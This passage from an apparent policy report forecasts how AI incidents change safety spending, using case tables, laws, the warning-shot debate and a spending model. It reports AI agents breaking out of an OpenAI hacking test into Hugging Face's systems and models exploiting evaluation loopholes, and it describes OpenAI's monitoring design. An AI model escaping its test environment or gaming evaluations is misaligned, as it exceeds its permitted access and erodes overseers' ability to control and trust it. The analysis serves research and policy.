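Popchanovska and colleagues found some response in 71% of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, which seems to contradict this. But they counted responses by anyone, including courts and governments, and they counted a company's denial of responsibility as a response. Heavily reported incidents also count more than once, because the figure is a share of articles. More usefully, they found that about 40% of the labels they assigned to responses did not fit an existing list of safety measures that other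 researchers had compiled from published frameworks. They added categories for these responses, including withdrawing features, paying compensation and going to court. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after an error that cost it $482 in refunds plus legal costs.

The better-known cases in the next table also ended mostly in restrictions. All six attracted national news coverage, so attention alone can't explain the differences between them. In the three cases involving teenagers or sexualised images, the harm listed is what plaintiffs or officials have alleged.

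| Case | Harm | Change to the product | Safety spending | Legal response | Position a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Tests stopped for nine months | Two operators per car instead of one | Arizona suspended tests | Small-scale tests |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian | National halt and software recall | Undisclosed | California suspended permits | Supervised tests |
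| Character.AI, sued October 2024 | Death of a 14-year-old | Safeguards, then a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Promised to fund a safety non-profit | California chatbot law | Ban announced |
| OpenAI, sued August 2025 | Death of a 16-year-old | Parental controls and age checks | Undisclosed | Federal inquiry and suits by nine states | Teenagers still had access |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of women and children | Limits on editing pictures of real people | Undisclosed | Investigations in several countries | Too early |
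| Waymo, November 2026 | No reported injuries | Freeway rides paused | Undisclosed | California barred it from freeways | Too early |

Uber's response shows how total spending can fall while each vehicle becomes safer. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's software detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. When tests resumed, it restored the second operator but used far fewer cars. A company that went from 100 cars with one operator each to ten cars with two would double its spending on operators per car but cut its total spending on operators by 80%.

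Toyota, Denso and SoftBank still put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit in April 2019, 13 months after the crash, but Uber agreed at the end of 2020 to sell the unit.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, fared worse. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits 22 days later, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Cruise also hired a chief safety officer, but General Motors planned to spend about $1 billion less on the company in 2024 and stopped funding its taxi business that December. Cruise could easily have spent a larger share of its budget on safety but less money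 on it overall.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. It announced new safeguards on the day the mother of a 14-year-old user sued it. A year later, it said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, who by its own account made up less than 10% of its users. The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026, and the lawsuits may have contributed.

OpenAI had more to lose by excluding teenagers from ChatGPT. It introduced parental controls about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued. In mid-October 2025, seven weeks after the suit, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of mental health concerns and would now relax most of those restrictions. The parental controls remained in place.

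The legal pressure on OpenAI lasted much longer. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (December 2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that it was still unsettled whether the law can hold a developer responsible for such deaths.

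*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits by eight state attorneys general, who followed Florida's example. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. As evidence, they cite its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, presumably the superalignment pledge of 2023. If courts accept that argument, breaking a promise about safety spending will become more expensive. Developers could respond by delivering the computing power they promise, but it would be cheaper to stop making measurable promises.

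The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, involved regulators with much stronger powers. After users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then said it would block such edits. Ofcom, the British regulator that opened an investigation, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. A fine that large could justify a lot of safety spending, but blocking a feature costs very little.

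Restrictions on Waymo's driverless cars came before anyone was hurt. Several of the cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after California's ban but kept its cars running on city streets.

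### Why companies restrict more than they invest

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm keeps doing whatever creates the risk and chooses only how much to spend on protection. An AI company can also withdraw the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feature earns $50 million a year and that a $30 million safeguard would halve the expected loss from accidents. If the company expects to lose $20 million without the safeguard, it does best to run the feature without it, for an expected profit of $30 million. If an accident raises that estimate to $60 million, the company would expect to lose $10 million on the feature with or without the safeguard, so it should withdraw the feature. With these figures, the safeguard is never the best choice, whatever the expected loss.

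If the feature earns $100 million, however, investing in the same safeguard is the best choice when the expected loss is between $60 million and $140 million. This would explain why Air Canada withdrew its chatbot while OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and added controls. Companies should therefore invest in safety mainly when an incident threatens a product that earns too much to withdraw.

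The clearest known increase in safety spending, OpenAI's monitoring of its riskiest work, fits this account. After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI could hardly stop developing them, so it paid to monitor them. The lawsuits that Bernard and Hendrix describe also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI therefore had both legal and technical reasons to keep paying for the monitoring.

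### Responses to warnings

Developers have also acted on dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper from earlier that year, found that a version of this system added about 24% to the computing cost of running a model. The deployed version may have cost less, but Anthropic's concern about weapons plainly led to some safety spending, including a cost that recurs with every request the classifiers check.

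The Chinese developer Moonshot chose a cheaper precaution before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The main sacrifice was ability, which would not appear in a safety budget. Moonshot had a particular reason to act early because it planned to publish the model's weights, which it could not restrict afterwards.

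In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Those safeguards should count as safety spending, but restricting access to the findings costs almost nothing. Because a government agency was involved, neither measure is good evidence of what developers would do without pressure.

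These examples probably make developers look more cautious than they are, because companies publicise the warnings they act on and seldom mention those they ignore. But they do show that safety spending can happen without a harmful incident. In each case the warning concerned a specific ability of the developer's own model, so it was much more precise than news of a breach at another company.

### What prompted the laws

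A law's contents often suggest what caused it. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The mother who had sued Character.AI a year earlier campaigned for it. The incidents clearly shaped this law, but campaigners did not get everything they wanted. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

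California's SB 53, signed two weeks earlier, covers the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No AI model had caused harm on that scale, so legislators were acting on a forecast rather than responding to an incident. Their first attempt, SB 1047, was introduced in February 2024, but the governor vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 drew on its recommendations. SB 53 was signed about 19 months after SB 1047 was introduced, compared with 12 months from the first Character.AI lawsuit to SB 243.

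| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Suicide procedures and reminders for children | Incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days | Forecast of danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Forecast of danger |
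| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Forecast of danger and other states' laws |
| Three federal proposals | Not law | A regulator able to block dangerous models | Forecast of danger and public concern |

The evidence for the Illinois entry is indirect. SB 315 resembles the laws in California and New York, and Illinois more plausibly imitated them than responded to a particular accident. State breach notification laws spread after the ChoicePoint breach, but the laws on advanced models have begun to spread without a comparable accident.

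The federal proposals probably have several causes. *Transformer* described them in December 2026 as bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and require tests of advanced models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow. That power makes sense only as a response to a forecast, since no past accident came from abilities growing too fast. Recent incidents could well have encouraged another part of the same bill, which would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people.

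Public concern helps such bills but does little to explain their details. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A legislator could cite that result in support of almost any restriction, so it is more useful for predicting that Congress will keep proposing bills than which one will pass.

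Lawmakers also lack a dependable count of incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that several research groups wanted a national database, which did not exist. Private and international trackers use different definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, and says they seem to get more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The AI Incident Database added only 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that some of them happened much earlier. A sudden rise in either count could be due to better record-keeping rather than greater danger.

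Regulators can act with less evidence than legislators need, and as with breaches, officials using existing powers moved fastest. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded details of testing, monitoring and safeguards from seven major chatbot developers in September 2025. The demand came within weeks of the first suit against OpenAI over a teenager's death. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after its crash.

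The new state laws may not add much to safety budgets, because they mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and large developers already have staff who do this. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 0.06% of what Anthropic probably spends on safety in a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but only for the practices it bans outright. The Illinois audits could have a larger effect from 2028, because developers will have to show an outside auditor that they ran the tests they promised in their published plans.

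## Deciding how far the security evidence carries over to AI

Most of the evidence on security budgets comes from ordinary companies buying protection against outside attackers. A handful of AI developers trying to control their own products may respond quite differently to an incident. The table lists the differences that seem to matter, with a judgement on each.

| Feature | Security breaches | Advanced AI | Effect on the response to an incident |
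|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The company and its customers | Mostly businesses that use the models, and the public | Smaller |
| Blame | Usually falls on one named company | Clear when a developer's own system misbehaves, often unclear after misuse | Uncertain |
| Frequency | Many every year | Serious incidents still rare | Larger |
| Proven remedies | Many for sale | Some for containing a model, few for correcting it | Smaller |
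| Benefit to the product | Usually small | Often considerable | Uncertain |
| Number of companies | Thousands | About five leading developers | Larger |
| Competition | Security spending rarely decides who wins | Safety work uses compute that could train the next model | Smaller |
| Motives apart from profit | Usually weak | Strong among some founders and staff | Uncertain |
| Pace | Budgets and defences change over months or years | Abilities change within months | Uncertain |

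### Who pays for an accident

A breached company bears at least some of the loss, but an AI developer can avoid much of it because other businesses build products on its models and lose customers when a model fails. In Tsoy's account, the developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each business then bargains with the developer over the price of access, adds its own safety training, and competes with the other businesses for sales. Only the businesses pay for accidents. A safer model is worth more to them, so the developer gains from safety, but it keeps only part of that added value after bargaining.

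When the businesses also do some safety training, Tsoy's results imply that:

developer's safety training ÷ amount that maximises joint profit = s^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here s is the share of the value that the developer keeps, and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the businesses' own tasks. Both are between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the developer does a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the combined profits of the developer and the businesses. The businesses make up the shortfall, but the total cost is higher.

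If the developer does all the safety training itself, fierce competition between the businesses can push its investment above the level that maximises joint profit.

In the model, if an accident makes future errors look more expensive, businesses that already do some safety training will do more. The developer will change its own investment only if it was doing all the training. A forecaster who watches only developers' budgets could therefore miss most of the response to an ordinary accident.

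Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. It assumes the developer isn't liable for accidents, although an extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. The model fits developers that sell mainly to businesses better than it fits ChatGPT, whose users can sue OpenAI directly.

Another assumption is that more safety training never makes a model less useful. That is reasonable for training a model to follow instructions, which developers would pay for anyway, but it doesn't hold for every safeguard. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests adds to the cost of every answer and sometimes annoys a legitimate customer. An incident may add little to spending on instruction training, because developers already budget for it, so the increase should show up mainly in spending on safeguards like the classifier.

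### Efficient spending and likely spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates how much a society should spend to avoid a catastrophe if it cares only about people alive today. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. The efficient amount also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk.

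In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The efficient amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The efficient amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

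These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose, such as a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, so they are not probabilities that the spending would be worthwhile. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praised the boldness of Jones's paper but pointed to "huge uncertainty" about its inputs.

Even so, actual spending is far below the efficient level. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, and the central estimate of worldwide AI safety spending in 2026 is $7.9 billion. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $1 trillion faces a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would destroy it, its owners' expected loss is $10 billion. By Jones's method, the expected loss to 340 million Americans from the same 1% risk is $34 trillion, about 3,400 times as much. Jones concludes that the labs' actions have huge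 externalities and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

Governments could correct this, but a good argument for doing so doesn't mean they will. Shulman and Thornley also conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, yet governments spend only about $200 million a year on AI safety. Jones's figures help in judging whether a budget is adequate, but they are a poor guide to next year's budget because neither companies nor governments base their budgets on this kind of analysis.

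### Blame, surprise and remedies

After a breach, investigators can usually say whose system the intruders entered, but showing that AI caused a harm is often harder. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed rules on ten incidents, including one in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology. Linking a pandemic to AI would be even harder. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and to blame AI for a pandemic they would also have to show that a chatbot had made a decisive difference to whoever built the pathogen.

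Blame is easiest to assign when a developer's own system acts without instructions. But if everyone blames one company's carelessness, its rivals may feel safe. When OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the security researcher Jake Williams suspected a failure in OpenAI's test laboratory. He asked why any business would trust the company again, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Businesses that agreed could move to another developer, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to spend on safety and its rivals a weaker one.

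Serious AI incidents are rarer than breaches, so developers can expect to learn more from each one. A company that already expects several attacks a year learns little from another. But the most famous AI incidents aren't necessarily the most informative. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends tools to flag viral but minor incidents that get too much attention. After such an incident, a developer might spend heavily on preventing an embarrassing answer and learn nothing about a more dangerous fault.

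A breached company can buy two-step logins and better backups, but AI developers have fewer proven remedies. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the model until it is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that more money would quickly produce a trustworthy model. It matters less for containment, because OpenAI could start monitoring its riskiest work within weeks of disclosing the break-in. Much of the money spent after an incident will probably go to monitoring, access controls and other measures that resemble security products.

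### Few developers and strong rivalry

In an industry of five equal companies, a 10% spending increase at one company raises total spending by 2%, compared with 0.1% in an industry of 100. The other four are also likely to notice, because they build similar systems and depend on the same public trust.

The American nuclear industry shows how strong that shared interest can be. Within nine months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the industry founded and paid for a body to inspect its plants, according to the newsletter The Option Space in *When have warning shots led to international…*. AI developers could fear a similar loss of trust. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that one large disaster could damage the whole AI industry. Futurism's *Blast Radius* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge has compared the danger to the Hindenburg disaster,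 which ended interest in airships.

Electric utilities mostly had local monopolies in 1979, so they could share the cost of inspections without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and chips. If one developer moves compute from training to safety, a rival could release a better model first. Developers will therefore prefer safety measures that don't delay the next model, unless a rule binds all of them equally.

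Some of the people who run these companies do seem to care about safety apart from profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that real danger is much nearer than it was three years ago, according to *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* (Council on Foreign Relations). In September 2026, Anthropic insiders alarmed Congress by warning that AI could end humanity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026) urged legislators to listen.

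These beliefs should raise safety spending in ordinary years, but they could make the response to an incident smaller. A founder who already expects an accident has less to learn from one than a founder who thought the danger was imaginary. An accident might still help worried employees win budget arguments, which they sometimes lose, as the collapse of OpenAI's superalignment team showed. Developers can also express concern without giving anything up, so a forecaster should give more weight to what they have sacrificed for safety.

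### Pace

Breached companies did most of their extra cybersecurity hiring four to six months after disclosure, and new laws often took years. AI changes much faster. The independent evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that rate, task length would grow about threefold in six months and a hundredfold in two years. A law that takes two years would govern systems very different from the one that prompted it. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policy analysis, includes among its recurring routes to disaster a hazard that changes faster than institutions can evaluate it and respond.

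Testing is also getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Additional spending on tests may therefore provide less assurance than it did a year earlier. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for firm evidence can leave people exposed.

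Developers and officials can respond faster than the security evidence suggests. A developer can move compute to safety work without first advertising for staff. In June 2026 the American government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Kahn and Forlini report that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards. This was even faster than the first pipeline directive, which took three weeks, and it happened without a disaster.

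Rapid progress might also bring incidents closer together. Suppose each incident adds the same amount to safety spending, and that this addition halves every year. If incidents happen every six months, the extra spending will eventually reach about 3.4 times the amount added by a single incident. But people get used to alarms, as company managers seem to have done with repeated hurricanes, so it is unclear whether more frequent incidents would keep spending high or make developers stop reacting.

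### The dispute over warning shots

People who study AI risk call an alarming but survivable incident a warning shot. They disagree about whether one would lead to effective action.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case that a crisis could lead to binding agreements on AI, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. They argue that competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies currently block such agreements, and that a crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction too damaging and weakening those who can veto a decision. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, makes the bolder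 prediction that AI research will be cut back substantially if an AI lab causes a major disaster, and rejects the argument that the weak response to COVID-19 shows governments would ignore such a disaster.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis leads to lasting new rules only if people see it as a shared danger rather than an isolated failure, and someone with accepted authority takes charge. Institutions able to carry out the decision usually have to exist already, and the main players need reasons to keep the rules after attention moves on.

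Warnings can lead to new spending as well as new laws. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Congress passed a major education law within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled by 1959. But the United States spent that money to catch up with a rival. A startling Chinese AI system could likewise increase American research funding, and the extra money might go to more powerful models rather than safer ones.

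*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most systematic sceptical case. To work, a warning shot has to happen early enough and be sudden, vivid and surprising. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and advocates need a policy ready. The essay tests several scenarios against these conditions and finds weaknesses in each. An AI-assisted pandemic would be vivid, but people might never connect it to AI, and governments might use more AI to prevent the next one. Cyberattacks could worsen too gradually for any single moment to shock people.

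In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients. Hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty software updates, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore concludes that such incidents usually lead to confusion, misattribution or acceptance, unless campaigners have already taught people how to interpret them.

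*Warning shots*, an essay on the blog The Real AI, questions whether politicians need a disaster before they take AI seriously. It argues that they could wait for most earlier disasters to happen because their own lives weren't at risk. If they realise that AI could kill them too, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war.

### What breaches suggest about the dispute

The breach record supports Wilkinson and colleagues' view that preparation is valuable. Officials moved fastest when they already had emergency powers, as after the Colonial Pipeline attack, or a pending bill, as in California. But the record gives less reason for optimism about how long the resulting rules last.

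Nuclear accidents follow the same pattern. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and the trust of both Cold War blocs. Fukushima received the same top severity rating in 2011 but led only to a non-binding plan, so a severe accident isn't enough to guarantee a treaty.

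Elmore's prediction of confusion fits bystanders better than victims. Organisations hit by ransomware filled gaps in their basic protection, so they didn't explain the attack away. By contrast, when a wave of attacks hit the health sector, most security heads there did not give it as the main reason for a larger budget. An incident also doesn't have to be vivid to prompt action if it affects the people in power. Few Americans noticed any effect of SolarWinds on their lives, but it reached federal agencies and soon led to an executive order. California legislators were victims of the breach that preceded their law. Both cases fit the theory that politicians act when they feel personally threatened.

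There is a serious risk that officials will choose the wrong remedy. After Equifax, Congress made credit freezes free but did not require companies to protect data better. After the attacks on American water systems in summer 2026, nobody had confirmed whether AI helped the hackers who disrupted utilities in Minnesota. The White House promoted a partnership on water security. The partnership is a sensible way to protect water, but it gives AI developers no reason to spend more on safety.

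People also disagreed about the remedy after the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Greg Casar wanted compulsory independent testing, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted unrestricted models so that defenders could use them freely. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict such models. By early December no federal law had followed, although OpenAI had paid for its new monitoring. Four and a half months is too short to rule one out, since Congress took ten months to pass its reporting law after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

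Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an immediate halt to work on more powerful general AI, so it would consider a 20% rise in safety budgets a failure, while a forecaster would consider it a large response. The breach record gives good reason to expect some extra spending after a prominent incident, but almost no reason to expect a halt.

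The security evidence cannot show whether a warning shot would come before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI abilities develop unevenly, so a system may attempt something dangerous before it is competent enough to succeed. The Hugging Face break-in was an alarming incident that people survived, but it doesn't follow that a more serious one will happen before a catastrophe. Every security breach left people able to investigate it and change their budgets afterwards, so the record contains no case in which the first serious failure left nobody able to respond.

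## Forecasting AI safety spending with and without a major incident

The estimates from security and AI fit into one formula for spending t years after the baseline year:

spending = B(1 + g)^t × (1 + A·r^t) + R

B is spending in the baseline year, and g is its yearly growth without an incident. A is the initial spending response to an incident, as a fraction of the baseline, and r is the fraction of that response that remains from one year to the next. R is spending that only happens because a law requires it. The breach studies give a first guess at A, floods and hurricanes give most of the evidence on r, and the record of breach laws gives R.

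Suppose B is 100, g is 40%, A is 20%, the half-life is two years (so r is 0.71) and R is zero. Suppose also that total AI spending doubles every year.

| Year | Safety spending without the incident | With the incident | Safety's share of AI spending without it (year 0 = 100%) | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 100% | 120% |
| 1 | 140 | 160 | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 196 | 216 | 49% | 54% |
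| 3 | 274 | 294 | 34% | 37% |

The incident adds about 20 to the safety budget every year, even as the response fades from 20% of the baseline to 7%, because the baseline budget grows by 40% a year while the percentage shrinks by 29%. The effect therefore looks lasting in dollars but is hardly noticeable in safety's share of AI spending.

### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, only one input changes at a time. The range for B has the same proportions as the low, central and high estimates for 2026. The upper value of R is 15% of the year-three baseline.

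| Input | Range | Spending in year three | Part due to the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 34 to 218 | 100 to 640 | 7 to 42 |
| g | 20% to 100% | 185 to 857 | 12 to 57 |
| A | 10% to 40% | 284 to 313 | 10 to 39 |
| Half-life | 1 to 6 years | 281 to 313 | 7 to 39 |
| R | 0 to 41 | 294 to 335 | 19 to 61 |

The forecast of total spending depends mostly on B and g. If g, the growth rate without an incident, were 43% instead of 40%, spending would reach about 293 in year three even if no incident occurred. A, the half-life and R mainly affect how much an incident changes spending, and a strong law could have a larger effect than the developers' own reaction.

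Safety's share also depends on how fast total AI spending grows. If the total rose by 50% a year instead of doubling, the share in year three after an incident would be 87% of its starting level rather than 37%.

### Estimating A from the Hugging Face break-in

Only one AI incident allows even a rough estimate of A. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking ability, that roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on a shared board, and that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

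OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then expanded its monitoring. It had already been monitoring its riskiest training runs and its internal use of advanced models, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as one called Sol has access to tools. Small detectors check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

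OpenAI's 20% overhead applies only to inference, the compute used to run the models, which is narrower than all the research the system covers. If the monitored inference costs $2.5 billion a year, which is a guess, the monitoring costs $500 million. OpenAI spends about $1.85 billion a year on safety under the central assumptions behind the 2026 baseline. If that includes the monitoring, the monitoring raised safety spending by 37%. If the monitored inference costs half as much, the increase is 16%.

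The break-in did not cause all of this. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that the company described a broader tightening of standards. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, so it had an incentive to appear to be acting independently of the break-in. But it also had a second reason to act. On 7 August it determined that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and its own rules committed it to pausing development at that point. Part of the increase therefore belongs in g, as a response to a warning.

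The monitoring estimate leaves out several costs. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly, increased the compute it uses to study how its models reason, paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. A delay can cost a developer more than any of its safety programmes without appearing in a safety budget. A reasonable value of A for a blamed developer is 30%, three times the estimate for a company after a breach.

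The clean-up was cheap. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI's investigation used 3 million hours of chip time, worth between $4 million and $15 million and probably about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the compute from its existing research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million of compute to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A payment like that would be compensation and would not change spending in later years.

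Spending on monitoring should last longer. Its cost grows with the amount of inference, so it is correct to express the response in the formula as a percentage of a growing budget. Developers may find cheaper ways to monitor, though, and spending could then fall without any loss of protection.

Other developers responded less. Forlini reports that Anthropic searched its own records after the break-in and found three unrelated cases of its models doing similar things. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A reasonable value of A for developers who are not blamed is 5%. If there are five developers of equal size and one is blamed, the response across the industry is 10%.

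### Inputs for the forecast

The forecast starts in December 2026, so the baseline already includes OpenAI's response, and "no salient incident" means no further incident. Growth will probably slow as the amounts get larger, so the forecast compounds a separate growth rate for each year instead of a constant g. If an incident happens after the baseline year, the exponent on r is the number of years since the incident. For simplicity, both salient cases assume that the incident happens in early 2027.

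| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety spending in 2026 | $6.6 billion | Judgement, using one measured share |
| Its growth without another salient incident | 100% in 2027, then 50% a year | Judgement |
| Developers' compute spending in 2026 | $160 billion | Judgement, using company figures and chip estimates |
| Growth in that compute spending | 120% in 2027, then 60% a year | Judgement; measured growth in 2026 was three- to fourfold at two developers |
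| Other payers | $2.1 billion in 2027, $4.5 billion in 2029 | Judgement, using some measured budgets |
| Response to many small incidents | 3%, renewed each year | Judgement |
| Response if one developer is blamed | 30% there, 5% at the other four | Judgement, using OpenAI's measured overhead |
| Response if the whole industry is blamed | 40% at every developer | Judgement |
| Half-life | 2 years for one developer, 3 years for the industry | Borrowed from breaches and natural disasters |
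| Spending compelled by law in 2029 | 2% of developers' safety spending for one developer, 15% for the industry | Borrowed from security and data protection law |
| Business lost if the whole industry is blamed | 10% in 2027, 20% in 2029 | Judgement |
| Extra from other payers in 2027 and 2029 | Small incidents: $0.1 billion, $0.3 billion. One developer: $0.2 billion in both. Industry: $0.7 billion, $1.5 billion | Judgement |

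In this forecast, safety spending grows more slowly than compute because developers have strong reasons to spend each new dollar elsewhere. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share filing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

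Anthropic also has little profit to spare. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic spends an estimated $1.7 billion a year on safety research and safeguards, which is about $425 million a quarter, or three-quarters of that loss. Shareholders who wanted to cut costs would notice spending of that size.

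### Four cases to 2029

The amounts in this table are only as reliable as the judgements used as inputs. The ranges should contain the true figure about four times in five. They assume that the 2026 baseline could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, and that growth could add an independent error of a factor of 1.4 by 2027 and 2.2 by 2029. The range for a large incident is wider because nobody knows how much business developers would lose.

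| | No salient incident | Many small incidents | One developer blamed | Whole industry blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending, 2027 | $15 billion (6–40) | $16 billion (6–42) | $17 billion (6–45) | $19 billion (6–55) |
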